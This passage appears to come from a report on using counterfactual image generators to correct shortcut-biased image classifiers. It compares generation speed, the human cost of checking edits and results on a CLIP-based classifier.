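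The six classifiers largely agreed on which generators were better. Effectiveness scores can therefore help researchers choose between generators, but a threshold such as 80% may not hold for another classifier or dataset.

### Speed and the cost of checking

The correction experiments used 1,000 counterfactual images for each classifier. SCE makes about one face photograph every 50 seconds on a single high-end GPU, so 1,000 take about 14 hours. DiDAE makes 14 a second and needs a little over a minute. DiDAE's advantage is smaller on tissue images, where it takes about 48 minutes to make 1,000 and SCE takes 14 hours.

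Slow generation also limits the evidence. The extended paper averages four runs for the faster generators but reports only one run for DiME, ACE and SCE on the hair and tumour tasks, because each run took days. On tumours, DiDAE leads SCE by 12.8 points (35.0% against 22.2%), which is not much more than the standard deviation of 10 points across DiDAE's own runs.

Faster generators are not necessarily worse. SCE, one of the slowest, had the largest gain on squares, but DiDAE was faster and did better on faces and tissue, the two kinds of real image. DAE was even faster on those images, but its gains were small.

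With a fast generator, checking the images can become most of the work. In most of these experiments, the teacher was a classifier trained on unbiased data. Anyone who had such a classifier would hardly need to correct the biased one, so in practice the teacher would usually be a person. The researchers also tried labelling directions instead of individual images to reduce the work. A person looks at several before-and-after pairs for one direction and decides whether the direction represents the shortcut. That decision applies to every image edited in that direction.

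Checking whole directions rather than individual images tests the effect of label quality, since some images inevitably get the wrong verdict. In single runs, the gain on squares was about the same whether directions (80.1%) or individual images (79.2%) were checked. On hair, it fell from 32.7% with individual checking to 20.9% with checking by direction. The researchers explain that the directions for faces are less cleanly separated, so one decision accepts or rejects a mixture of good and bad images. Checking by direction therefore works best when the generator is good at changing one thing at a time.

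### Correcting a classifier built on CLIP

The experiment closest to a multimodal model corrected a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image vectors to recognize blond hair. The linear classifier's gain was 70.6%, compared with 32.7% for a separate image classifier trained from scratch. One likely reason is that DiDAE edits the same vectors the linear classifier uses. The correction did not change CLIP itself or involve text, so it is unclear whether the same images would improve how well CLIP matches images with captions.

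The researchers also tried removing the direction for a person's sex from CLIP's vectors without generating any images, but the gain was only 22.6%. They suggest that CLIP represents the same concept in several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves the others, whereas edited images teach the classifier to ignore the concept wherever it appears.

CLIP's training data are far more varied than photographs of faces, and varied images are harder to edit. In a test on photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers counted how many edits should have changed the classifier's answer according to the vectors, and how many did once the generator had produced the image. For the direction representing a jet of water, 444 edits should have changed the answer and 109 did. In 92 of those 109, CLIP's encoding of the new image also showed the intended change. For another direction, 309 edits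 should have changed the answer, but only 4 did so and also showed the intended change.
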